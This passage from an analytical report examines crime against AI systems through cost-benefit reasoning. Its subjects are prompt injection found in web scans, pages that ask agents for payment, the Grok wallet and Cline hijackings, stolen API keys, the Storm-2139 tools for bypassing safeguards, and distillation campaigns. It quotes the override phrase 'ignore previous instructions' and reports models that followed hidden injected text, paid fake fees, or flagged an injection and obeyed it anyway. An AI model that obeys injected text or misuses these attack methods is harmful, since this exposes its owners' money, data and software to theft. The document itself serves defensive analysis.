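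In a larger operation in December 2022, police seized the addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, found that 25 of the 48 returned, half of those within 19 hours. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent, but recovered within about six weeks. The takedown may have caused only part of this drop, since two of the four sets of records also show a significant dip at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 came back, typically within two days, and attacks did not fall measurably.

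These results match the two-shop example. A customer who loses one booter can find another that does the same thing at about the same price. About a quarter of the visitors to the seized sites tried more than one of them.

Yet the booters that returned attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than before. Attacks recovered anyway, and Vu and colleagues suggest that brand-new booters or other methods made up the difference. Some operators left the market. *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post on the same research, would count a shift from casual tools for teenagers to niche services for committed criminals as a success.

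Small obstacles seem to deter many casual customers. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 per cent of the vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to earlier research cited by Collier and colleagues. Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. While the adverts ran, from December 2017 to June 2018, attacks on British targets stopped growing, but attacks on American targets kept rising. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and its effect disappeared soon after it ended.

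The agency later set up fake booters, which collected registrations and then displayed a warning. Members of HackForums advised each other to avoid such sites completely. Customers who can't tell a real booter from a police trap have less reason to use any booter, much as hidden protection at some shops lowers an attacker's return from all shops. But the decoys ran at about the same time as the seizures, so their separate effect on the number of attacks is unknown.

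### Moving between AI systems

No published study seems to have followed attackers from one AI provider to another, so the size of any displacement between providers can only be inferred. The closest evidence comes from ordinary fraud, where card thieves who were refused tried again within minutes, and sellers of Russian phone verifications switched to other countries' numbers.

An attack written as text costs almost nothing to copy, so a message that fools one company's model can immediately be tried on another's, though it may not work as well. Suppose the message in the voucher case succeeds once in 5,000 attempts on a second company's model. Each attempt then earns 0.8 cents on average and costs 0.5 cents, so an attacker who developed the message for that model alone would need 7.3 million attempts to break even. An attacker who has already spent the $20,000 developing it for the first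 model has only the $2,000 expected punishment left to cover, which takes about 670,000 attempts. The spending on the first attack therefore makes the second model a target too.

This does not mean that the first company caused the problem by fixing its model. If the attack runs automatically, the attacker can use it on both models from the start, so blocking it on the first ends the losses there without increasing attacks on the second. Displacement occurs when something limits how much he can do at once, such as his own time or the number of money mules he can find. For example, a gang with twenty mules will use them on whichever system still makes money.

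Banning individual users is different because a banned user still wants what the model gave him. He can open another account, use another provider or download a free model and run it on his own computer. If he wants phishing emails, a downloadable model may well be almost as good, so he loses little by switching. He loses more if his task needs the most capable model available. If he does run a model himself, no provider can see what he asks for. The PayPal case suggests that casual misusers may not bother to switch even when they could, but the misusers in that case were gamers buying a cheap service. People committing profitable crimes would probably try harder.

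Downloadable models also resemble older cars without immobilisers, because nobody can recall or fix the copies people already have. Old cars eventually go to the scrapyard, but a copied file doesn't wear out, so an attack that the big providers have all blocked may keep working on it for years.

Providers of hosted models can reduce displacement by telling each other which attacks they have blocked. The immobiliser rule had a similar advantage because it covered every manufacturer, so a thief who wanted a new car could not switch to another make. In the two-shop example, if both shops had added checks at the same time, the thief would have gone straight to the warehouse.

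Providers could also measure displacement by sharing their counts of attempted attacks. Suppose attempts at provider A fall from 1,000 a day to 400 after a fix, while attempts at a similar provider B rise from 500 to 650 and attempts at a third service, which these attackers have no use for, stay the same. Then about a quarter of the attempts that stopped at A moved to B, and the fix prevented 450 a day overall. Using only its own records, A would conclude that the fix had prevented 600, and B would see only an unexplained rise.

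## AI assistants and agents: what prompt injection on the live web shows

An AI agent that reads web pages, answers email and pays bills for its owner should attract more attackers than most AI systems do. A thief who controls it can spend, open or run whatever the owner lets it. Attackers can reach it easily because its work includes reading strangers' text, and language models can't reliably distinguish text they should act on from text they should only read.

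Routine activity theory therefore predicts more attacks as agents spread and owners give them more power. If attackers respond to reward, they should also increasingly target payments and data they can sell.

Researchers have shown many times that prompt injection can work. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July, with targets ranging from Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, to an agent's stored memory. Checking whether thieves do the same is easier than it was for bank fraud, because anyone can find an injection on a public web page.

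### Injections in a billion web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million sites. They used about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and added results from two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They searched for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and found 31,206 matches. Many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so they reviewed the matches and identified 15,387 real injections.

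In Common Crawl, the injections were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. An agent that read a hundred random pages a day would encounter one every three or four years.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Typical request to an AI reader |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems | 8,894 | Print random numbers or endless nonsense |
| Protect content | 4,093 | Don't copy this page or train on it |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | Put a certain word in the reply |
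| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something unrelated |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | Recommend this product or cite this page |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal secrets or hidden instructions |

The numbers add up to more than 15,387 because some injections have several aims. Only 13, about one in 1,200, were meant to obtain data, and nine of those targeted only the operator's instructions to the model, which would be hard to sell. The classification has no category for payments.

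Many of the people who write these injections are not attackers in the ordinary sense. Site operators wrote 78 per cent of them, and Khodayari and colleagues think the main conflict is between people who publish content and the AI programs that collect it. A photographer who hides a line telling AI crawlers to print gibberish is trying to protect her own work, which makes her the guardian and the crawler the intruder in routine activity terms.

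The location of the injections also suggests that few thieves were involved. Thieves would want to reach agents on popular sites, and could do so by posting comments. But visitors' comments accounted for only 1.8 per cent of the injections in Common Crawl, and rates were lower on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones. Most injections were also old. Of the pages with injections that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66 per cent already contained one then. Thieves would probably have to revise their text as models changed, whereas a copyright notice can stay the same for years.

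However, the search would have missed careful attackers, because it could find only known phrases, mostly in English, and didn't cover pages behind a login. A site can also show its hidden text only to AI agents and serve an innocent page to the archive. The 13 attempts at data theft are therefore a minimum. The Common Crawl figures describe the web in October 2025.

### How often models followed the text

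Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections worked. They chose 100 different ones, gave the pages to 13 language models in four formats, and asked for a summary each time. They checked all 5,200 answers by hand.

| Format of the page | Answers that followed the injection | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text only | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Source code (HTML) | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
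| Full server response, including technical headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models followed 8 per cent of the injections in plain text, compared with 2.4 to 3.4 per cent for the other groups. Converting a page to plain text removes the evidence that someone hid a sentence, for example by putting it in white text on a white background. A model given the page's structure can detect that the sentence was hidden from human readers.

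Many of the longer inputs didn't fit into the smaller models, so those runs failed and the models could not follow an injection. Excluding the failed runs raises the rate to only about 1.4 per cent for source code and 0.3 per cent for the full response, so most of the advantage over plain text remains.

In six cases, a model pointed out a hidden prompt injection but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

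These rates may overstate or understate how often a real theft would succeed. The models could only write summaries, and a model that follows a harmless instruction to print random numbers might still refuse to send money. Real agents also have safeguards that the test left out. But pranksters and annoyed site owners wrote most of the injected text, probably without testing it. A thief would try different wordings against a popular model until one worked, as spammers do with their drafts.

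### Later scans

In April 2026, Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl. It looked for known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to sort the matches by intent and had people check the results. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries or efforts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to send AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and at least one looked like a website owner's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

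But the number of malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, the number would roughly triple in a year, though from a small base. Google gave no counts, and the archive's monthly editions vary between 2 and 3 billion pages, so part of the rise could come from a larger archive.

Google's explanation resembles the expected-profit formula. Attackers used to gain little from injection because it was difficult and a hijacked AI system often could not carry out a malicious action reliably. Google expects attacks to increase now that agents can do more and criminals can automate their own work. The theory also predicts this, but a three-month trend is weak evidence for it.

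The other scans come from companies that sell protection against these attacks. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, analyses injections that the company's monitoring picked up. The most common aim was again to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6 per cent), followed by destroying data (14.2 per cent) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5 per cent).

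Unit 42 grades injections, including those that attempt data destruction, by the harm they would do if they worked, not by how likely they are to work. In one of its examples, a hidden comment instructs any AI reader to delete its database. The author would earn nothing if an agent complied and cannot choose whose database is deleted. This looks more like vandalism or a warning to crawlers than a crime for profit. A milder page contains an instruction for AI readers to print the word "cabbage" five million times.

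The injections aimed at moderation have a clearer commercial purpose. In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a scam advertisement for "military" sunglasses, with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, most of them hidden from human readers. Like a spammer, the scammer wrote everything the model would read, and making 24 attempts took little more effort than making one. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack getting past a working ad-review system.

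### Pages that ask for money

Security companies have also found pages that contain instructions for AI agents to make payments. Unit 42 lists four, one each for a subscription, a donation, running shoes and a $5,000 PayPal transfer. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a report for the security company Forcepoint, describes the same $5,000 request and a different donation request. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a page with instructions to pay for a fake software licence, and links it to the same account on the code-sharing site GitHub as the running shoes page.

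So seven reported cases come from at most five people or groups, and some of the cases may not be serious. Sewani thinks the $5,000 request was ready to use because it gives the exact amount and steps. But the PayPal account has "shifty" in its name, which fits a joke at least as well as a fraud.

The most convincing example is the fake licence, advertised on a page that imitated a programming tool's documentation and ranked high in searches for it. Hidden text told AI agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error and could pay by card or cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent that could browse and pay with no spending limit, without putting real money at risk. Four of the models paid, including two versions of Google's Gemini.

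The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received only payments larger than the fee, so there is no sign that any agent paid into it, though card payments would not appear there. The page also showed the same fee to human programmers, so the scammer could have built it for them and added the hidden text with little extra effort.

Zscaler's other example was a copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text calling it the official site. The attack uses the agent to reach its owner, who might trust its recommendation and log in. None of the 26 models accepted the copy when Zscaler also showed them the real site. Without the real site, one model accepted the copy when it appeared among other sources, and another accepted it when it appeared alone. An agent that looks up a company's known address before judging a page would probably avoid most such mistakes.

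### How many agents must visit

In the expected-profit formula, a web page has a fixed cost F but almost no cost per attempt, because the agents come to it. Spam loses money on every message if too few people buy, whereas a page can profit from any success rate above zero if enough agents visit. With c at zero, the number of visits needed to break even is

N = (F + q·D) / (s·V·m)

Suppose a thief's web page costs him $1,000, including promotion in search results and the expected punishment, and he keeps 80 per cent of what agents pay. The costs are invented, but the success rates below come from the two experiments.

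| Evidence for the success rate | s | Visits needed if each payment is $3 | Visits needed if each payment is $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari, full server response | 0.2% | 208,000 | 6,250 |
| Khodayari, source code or snapshot | 1.1% | 37,900 | 1,140 |
| Khodayari, plain text, all models | 3.9% | 10,700 | 320 |
| Khodayari, plain text, small models | 8% | 5,200 | 160 |
| Zscaler, four of 26 models paid | 15% | 2,700 | 80 |

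A prompt injection page can make money only from agents that can pay without asking their owners. If one AI visitor in 1,000 can do so, a $3 page with a success rate of 1.1 per cent needs about 38 million AI visits to become profitable, more than an obscure site could attract. If one in 20 can, it needs about 760,000. The page could therefore become profitable without any change in the models if more people let their agents spend money.

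A small payment request can earn a thief more than a large one. A $100 request earns as much as a $3 one if it succeeds a thirty-third as often, but an owner who sets a $20 limit blocks it completely, while a $3 fee passes under most limits and may escape the owner's notice. A $5,000 request would need only 23 visits at a success rate of 1.1 per cent, but the actual rate would be close to zero because few people would let an agent spend that much unsupervised.

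Requiring the owner's approval lowers the thief's success rate. If owners approved one fraudulent payment in 20, the thief would need 20 times as many visits.

An average success rate can also mislead, because agents on the same model tend to make the same mistake. Zscaler's result could mean that agents built on four of the models would nearly always pay and the rest never would. If a popular payment service chose one of those four, the thief would need only about 420 visits from its agents at $3 each. But he would lose that income as soon as the service changed its model or blocked the text.

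These numbers apply only if a page has to recover its costs from agents. A scam page that already makes money from people doesn't have to, and its owner can add hidden text asking agents for payment on the chance that one pays. Such requests should therefore appear on the web well before they bring in much money.

### Tools for sale and easier victims

Web pages are only one way to reach an agent. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, found criminals advertising tools that put hidden instructions into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, from about $150 a month. A calendar invitation, which a scan of the public web would miss, can appear in someone's diary before they accept it, and an assistant that summarises the day's meetings may then read the hidden instruction without the owner doing anything.

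A buyer who keeps 80 per cent of what he steals would need to steal only about $190 a month to cover the subscription. The price won't stop anyone who can make the tools work, but it isn't clear that many can. The advertisements show only that sellers expect customers, and Proofpoint doubted that an AI agent would act on the text in one of the sample PDFs because of where the tool had put it.

Proofpoint also found that criminals had shifted to attacking AI systems to a smaller extent than many security managers expected. It suspects that they have little reason to change while tricking people works so well. Proofpoint's main business is protecting people's email, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but the view is consistent with what Google saw on the web.

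Criminals can profit from interest in agents without attacking one. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a supposed trading agent that installs malware when people download it. The malware replaces the cryptocurrency wallets in the victim's browser with copies that send the passwords to the thief. The thief gets everything in the wallet, whereas hijacking a real trading agent would give access only to what its owner allowed it to trade. The thief also doesn't have to work out which model the agent uses.

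### The Grok wallet

At least one thief has taken a large sum through an agent. Bankr runs a bot that trades and sends cryptocurrency when users type requests in ordinary language, including in public posts on X. The bot automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and it created one for Grok, xAI's chatbot.

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet sent in morse* reconstructs the theft of 4 May 2026. The attacker first gave Grok's wallet a membership token that, by most accounts, expanded its power to transfer money. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code, which Grok translated in a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens, worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000.

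AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* reports that the recipient soon sold the tokens. Bankr's developer said 80 per cent of the money was later returned, and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports a dispute over the rest. If the attacker kept that remainder, the profit was between $31,000 and $40,000 for very little work. Returning most of the money may have been prudent, since the attacker had used a public X account and the transfers were on a public ledger.

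Grok's wallet was an attractive target for thieves because anyone could see its contents, send Grok a message and find out within minutes whether the attack had worked. Thieves also didn't need anyone to approve the payment. An earlier version of Bankr's bot ignored replies from Grok to prevent such attacks, but the developers left that rule out when they rewrote the software. They have since added a stronger block.

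In the same month, BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reported that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets on Bankr, and that the platform had promised to repay the users. Thieves will look for any weakness in a service known to hold money, whether or not it is in the language model.

### An intruder in a coding tool

The other well-documented case involved Cline, an AI coding assistant. Its developers used a bot, powered by Anthropic's Claude, to sort the bug reports that anyone can file on GitHub. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that a malicious report could let an attacker hijack the bot and from there obtain the password-like token that Cline used to publish new versions. He published his findings on 9 February 2026, after getting no response from Cline.

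An unknown person used the flaw eight days later, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attack's first step to an instruction in the title of a bug report. The intruder then released an unauthorised version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, on users' computers. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

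The intrusion is certain, but it may not have caused any financial loss. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Cline said that it had found no evidence of exposed user data and that OpenClaw was not malicious. The same release could have carried a password-stealing program, and programmers' computers often hold valuable passwords, so the intruder either didn't want money or failed to use the opportunity.

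The attack probably would not have happened without Khan's report, which removed almost all the work of developing it. The intruder could have found the flaw independently, but that is less likely because the attack came only eight days after the report. Warnings like Khan's are still useful, since without them developers may never learn that a problem exists, and Cline could have acted before he published.

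### Mass attacks and chosen targets

Most people behind the injections found in web scans address any AI system that reads the page, but the attackers of Bankr and Cline each picked one agent, knew what it could access and wrote text for it alone. These were targeted attacks in Herley's sense, which are profitable only when value is concentrated and visible, as it was in Grok's wallet and Cline's publishing token.

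The scans are therefore good evidence that few thieves were scattering payment requests across the public web up to early 2026, but poor evidence about the risk to an agent with a well-known wallet or access to a company's software releases. The operator of such an agent should expect someone to study it, even if injections are rare on ordinary pages. An agent that compares hotel prices and cannot book anything faces much less risk.

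The most dependable protection is to limit what a fooled agent can do. Bankr's documentation describes a read-only mode and lists of approved recipients, which don't depend on the model's judgement. A limit of $1,000 a day on Grok's wallet would have cut the theft by more than 99 per cent, even if Grok and the bot had made the same mistakes. If Cline had kept its bug-sorting bot separate from the system that publishes releases, the instruction in the bug report's title would probably have caused nothing worse than a sorting error.

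## Theft of model access, computing power and capabilities

The intruders at Bankr and Cline used a language model to reach a wallet and a publishing token. Other thieves want the AI itself, whether to use a strong model without paying, run their own programs on the machines behind it, or build a rival model from its answers. Model access, computing power and capabilities score quite differently on CRAVED, Clarke's list of what makes a product attractive to thieves.

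| | Paid access | Computing power | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealable | High: looks like the owner's use until the bill comes | Medium: slows the owner's machine | Medium: takes a conspicuous number of questions |
| Removable | High: a key is one line of text | Low: the thief must use it where it is | Medium: takes many answers, then training |
| Available | High: owners leave keys in public code | High: many servers have no password | High: anyone with an account can ask |
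| Valuable | High | Low to medium: many machines run free models | Very high, but only to AI developers |
| Enjoyable | High | Low | Low |
| Disposable | High: sells by the month | Medium: can mine cryptocurrency | Low: few buyers could use the answers |

The scores are rough judgements. They suggest that model access should attract many ordinary thieves, while capabilities should attract only the few companies that can train a large model.

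### Leaked keys and their buyers

Companies usually pay for a model through a key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request so that the provider knows whom to bill. Programmers leave keys in code they publish, and intruders find more on computers they have broken into. In May 2024 the cloud-security company Sysdig described thieves who had stolen cloud credentials to sell access to Anthropic's Claude. It called the practice "LLMjacking" and estimated that a thief could run up more than $46,000 a day in charges on a victim's account.

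Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports more than 85,000 requests made with stolen credentials, 61,000 of them within three hours on one day in July. About 95 per cent of the prompts were for recreational role-play, mostly sexual. Some buyers of stolen access could not get the service legitimately because a provider had banned them or they lived in sanctioned countries. One was apparently a student at a Russian university working on a chatbot project.

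Sellers put stolen keys behind a relay, a server that passes on customers' requests. Customers get a password to the relay but never see the keys, so they cannot copy them and start a competing service. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) describes one relay that charged $30 for 30 days. In four and a half days it handled 132,651 requests and 2.2 billion tokens.

The relay's software valued this use at $21,868, counting all the text as input, which providers bill at a lower rate than output. Sysdig averaged the two rates and got nearly $50,000. The lower figure is probably closer, because requests averaged about 16,700 tokens, far more than a typical reply, which suggests that most of the text was input. Role-play chats are long, and the program resends the earlier conversation with each new message.

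Even at the lower figure, the use would cost the keys' owners about $143,000 a month. The seller would need almost 4,800 customers to take in that much, and only 18 were using the relay when Sysdig looked. With 500 customers, he would take in $15,000 a month, about a tenth of the owners' loss, but he can accept that because the owners pay for the usage.

Rapid7 points out that stolen business accounts may hold source code, legal drafts and customer data as well as keys.

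### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group it calls Storm-2139, which had collected customers' access keys from public sources. Some members wrote tools to get past the safeguards on Microsoft's AI services, and others adapted and sold the tools. Users of the tools made images that a paid subscription would not have allowed, many of them sexual images of celebrities.

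The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Members began blaming each other, and some appear to have sent tips to Microsoft's lawyers. One message described a relay with more than 3,500 users, which at $30 each would bring in $105,000 a month, though the sender may have been a rival with reason to exaggerate.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names in case of a criminal investigation, and it was still preparing referrals to the police.

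The trade continued after the action, much as booters did after police seizures, although Microsoft called the action a powerful deterrent and it may have deterred this group. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), a study for the company Pillar Security, describes a marketplace, silver.inc, that resold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60 per cent below the list price. The marketplace took PayPal, advertised on Discord and Telegram, and was still running when the study came out in January. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that sellers on criminal forums offered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in 2026. The two sellers it describes were new to the forums and quickly found interested buyers.

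### Scans for exposed model servers

Silver.inc also looked for model servers that their owners had left open to the internet. Ollama, a popular program for running downloadable models, requires no password by default. Cohen and Fogel describe how one set of machines scans for open servers, a second tests them two to eight hours later, and the marketplace sells access to those that work.

Several groups have measured such scans with honeypots, which are decoy servers with no legitimate users. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, ran Ollama decoys over the winter of 2025–26. Two academic studies followed. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) imitated nine kinds of AI server and several commercial services, and *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) ran four Ollama decoys in a commercial cloud and a university network.

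| Study | Period | Traffic | How it was distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions | 88% came from two addresses in eleven days |
| Cohen and Fogel | December 2025 to January 2026 | 35,000 sessions | 972 a day on average |
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | Eight weeks, May to July 2026 | 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses | 71% of addresses sent only one request |
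| Elzer and colleagues | 84 days, June to September 2026 | 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses | 79% asked only about the server and its models |

These counts make the threat look larger than it is. In Elzer's study, one address sent 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of the total, to a single decoy. One of GreyNoise's two busy addresses lies in a block that Cohen and Fogel link to silver.inc, so the two companies may have counted the same people. GreyNoise thinks security researchers probably ran the other campaign it saw.

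Few visitors tried to do anything useful with the decoys. More than half of the prompts that Elzer and colleagues recorded were arithmetic questions, such as seven times eight, and only 19 were requests for something like a drug recipe. Arithmetic is an easy way to check that a real model is answering. The decoys had no model behind them, and the medium-interaction ones could do little beyond simple arithmetic, so a thief who asked anything harder would have left. Honeypots of this kind are therefore good for counting people who look for open servers, but not for estimating how many would go on to use one.

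Computing power was a minor attraction. Elzer and colleagues recorded attempts to install cryptocurrency-mining software, but the great majority of the traffic was discovery and testing. Some scanners may have been after paid access, because a badly configured server can pass requests on to a commercial model at the server owner's expense. GreyNoise thinks the two busy addresses it observed were looking for such servers.

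The most purposeful visitors in Hammouchi and Lenzini's study were also after keys. Three IP addresses sent 601 requests carrying a program that would have searched the server for keys to OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Stripe and many other services. A second version, which covered more cloud services, arrived three days after the first. Three addresses at one site can't show how common such programs are, but the target makes sense, since a key is easier to steal and resell than time on someone's graphics card.

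### Millions of questions to Claude

A developer who wants a model's capabilities can train their own model on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send more than 16 million questions. Most of the questions targeted Claude's strongest skills, such as coding and using software tools. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers.

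Anthropic says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Copying continued after Anthropic exposed these campaigns. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

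The company whose product was copied supplied these figures, and it also argues that such copying strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. But other American developers have made similar complaints. Google, for example, reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

### What the answers cost

The average request on Sysdig's relay was worth about 16.5 cents at list prices. Role-play on older models is only a rough guide to what a competitor's requests would cost. The last column assumes a 50 per cent discount, the middle of silver.inc's range.

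| Campaign against Claude | Exchanges | At 16.5 cents each | At half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | $25,000 | $12,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | $560,000 | $280,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | $2.1 million | $1.1 million |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | $25 million | $12 million |

The copier still needs chips, engineers and a model to train, so the answers replace only part of the cost of development. But a company with a development budget of $500 million would recover the cost of even the Alibaba campaign, at list price, by saving 5 per cent of that budget. The early view that stealing a model isn't profitable therefore now looks wrong.

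DeepSeek said that training its V3 model cost $5.6 million. American security agencies call that figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. If DeepSeek asked Claude only the 150,000 questions that Anthropic counted, the answers would have added less than 0.5% to the figure, though it may have asked other companies' models far more. The larger omission is probably the cost of the research that preceded the final training run.

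### The dispute over distillation

The NSA, CISA and FBI made that criticism in September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the advisory accuses Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three firms Anthropic originally named. The advisory says that distillation is the "critical core" of the firms' development and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

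The advisory describes distillation as a legitimate research technique, and Anthropic's complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of service. The dispute is therefore about whether these companies were entitled to the models' answers.

The public evidence doesn't show how much the answers helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI progress.

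Some details in the advisory weaken its stronger claim. It says that DeepSeek used a list of American models to train V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released months after both, so its answers could have improved only later versions. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. DeepSeek, whose models attracted the most attention, accounts for about 1 per cent of the exchanges in Anthropic's February count, though Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service.

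According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as providers get better at blocking distillation. Effective blocking should widen the gap between Chinese and American models if distillation really is the core of Chinese AI development, but change it much less if distillation is one factor among several.

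### How providers guard their answers

A provider can't lock up its answers, because they are what it sells. It can limit how many one customer gets, make new accounts expensive, and look for accounts that belong together. The first two measures need each other. A copier who wants Q answers, and can get k from each account before the provider stops him, must spend

a·Q/k

on accounts, where a is again the price of an account. Suppose a strict identity check raised that price to $50, from the pennies that a text-message check costs. The 24,000 accounts of the first three campaigns would cost $1.2 million, a little under half of the $2.7 million that the answers were worth at list price. The 3,500 accounts in the Alibaba campaign would cost $175,000, less than 1 per cent of the value of the answers, because each one delivered about 43,000 of them. Identity checks do little against a copier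 who can use each account that heavily.

A low limit on requests per account would fix this but frustrate legitimate customers. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, each account sent a request about every 100 seconds, day and night, which is more often than Michael Smith's music accounts played songs. Nobody listens to music around the clock, but an honest company's coding agents might well send that many requests.

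Providers therefore also look for links between accounts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Anthropic now shares such signs with other AI companies and cloud providers. The agencies recommend comparing what a customer pays with how much it uses. They also suggest slightly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, which would make the copied answers less valuable. Honest customers who are wrongly suspected would also get worse answers and might never find out why.

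These measures work poorly against a stolen key, because it belongs to a customer the provider has already checked. The key's owner is best placed to catch the theft, but Sysdig found thieves switching off the logs that would show their prompts. A spending limit works even if nobody notices the theft. The relay's snapshot listed one Amazon key and Claude use worth about $3,900 a day at the lower estimate. If that key paid for all of it, a limit of $500 a day would have cut the owner's loss by 87 per cent.

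### Little legal risk abroad

Detection does little to deter a copier if no punishment follows. Anthropic has publicly named the companies, but they lost no lawful access because it did not sell to them anyway. Distillation is not in itself a crime, and an American judgment for breach of contract is hard to collect from a company whose assets are in China. Lawfare doubted that Washington's plans would deter Chinese labs. In the expected-profit formula, the probability of detection, q, may therefore be close to one while the expected penalty, q·D, stays close to zero.

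Buyers of stolen keys who live abroad also run little risk. Using another person's key is a crime in many countries, but a single buyer on a $30 plan is hardly worth an extradition request. Sellers face more risk, particularly in countries that cooperate with American police, and the two members of Storm-2139 in Illinois and Florida face the most.

### Why thieves seldom take the model itself

A thief with a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run it without an account, usage limits or fees. Few such thefts are publicly known. In 2022, intruders took software and image models from NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-written stories. Two later leaks came from people who already had permission to use the models. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 after the company had shared it with researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in 2024 through an employee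 of one of its customers. Axios mentions a former Google engineer whom American prosecutors charged in 2024 with passing AI trade secrets to two Chinese companies, but those secrets were not a finished model's weights.

Keys are easier to carry off than model weights, which explains part of the difference. A key is about a hundred characters long, while a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, about ten billion times as much. Sending a terabyte over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. The weights of a large model are therefore among the few digital goods that are slow to move, and a company can make them slower to steal by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that hold them.

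Access keys are easier to steal than model weights because thousands of customers hold keys, many of them without security staff, while a developer can keep its weights on a small number of machines and let few employees near them. Stolen weights would also be hard to sell, since the largest models need expensive hardware to run and selling a copy openly could prompt the owner to trace it. Free downloadable models have reduced demand for stolen copies of all but the best models.

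Theft of model weights can go unnoticed, because the owner still has the original and a competent thief who wanted the weights for private use would have no reason to sell or publish them. In most known cases, somebody put the model online, so these cases are a poor guide to the total number of thefts.

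## Ordinary users, protesters and states as attackers

Most of the attackers described so far wanted money or something money could buy. Others attack AI systems to get a job interview, to amuse their friends, or because they hate what a system stands for. People have set fire to several driverless taxis, for example, which earned them nothing.

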